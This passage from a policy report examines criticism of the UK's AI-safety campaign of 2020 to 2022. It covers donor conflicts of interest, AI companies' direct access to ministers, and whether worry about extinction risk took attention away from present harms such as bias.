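Later critics disagreed about whether the movement's donors helped or threatened AI companies. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) listed advisers' links to effective altruist funders and to Google, and argued that talk of doom benefits big technology companies by distracting from their present conduct and helping to keep out competitors. In the United States, the investor David Sacks complained of "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) traced this money largely to the effective altruism community, some of whose organisations want strict regulation or a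 pause in AI development.

There were conflicts of interest. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, according to CSER's announcement, CLTR and CSER published a joint response to the government's computing review with GovAI and OpenAI. An organisation that advises ministers on controlling AI companies should be careful about writing its advice with one of them.

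The APPG published the names of its funders, and there is no evidence that a donor dictated any of the 19 recommendations. The recommendations also do not clearly favour AI companies. Closer monitoring would have put the companies under more scrutiny, but public money for safety research might have paid for work the companies should have funded themselves.

Ministers also hear from AI companies directly. New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat, and later presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution. Independent researchers are a useful counterweight, although less so if their donors own shares in the same industry. Publishing donors' names lets people look for bias, but a few donors still helped to decide which dangers had full-time advocates in Westminster.

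### Remote dangers and present harms

Another common objection is that worrying about future AI takes attention away from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains that this might happen because, if people believe AI could cause human extinction, that possibility "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". The government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 drew similar criticism. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* reported complaints about its "doom-laden focus" and narrow guest list but said Sunak deserved credit for holding it.

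There is little sign that attention to extreme risks displaced attention to AI's existing harms before 2023. Ministers told regulators to put serious existing concerns ahead of hypothetical ones, and announced new money for AI ethics but none specifically for technical safety research. The proposed monitoring team and technical experts would also have helped officials find biased or unreliable systems.

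The objection became more convincing later, when ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute and moved its focus away from bias. Until then, the institute had worked on social problems as well as security. These included the risk that AI used in transport or emergency services would reinforce bias, as Fortune (2025) reported. But its new priorities included cyber attacks and crime, which are not remote dangers.

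The campaign of 2020–2022 contributed only slightly to this. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were already panicking when Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, after hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a letter warning of extinction from AI. The researchers could fairly say that a government can fund work on both present and future harms, but ministers have more difficulty giving both their full attention, and they have paid less attention to bias since 2023.
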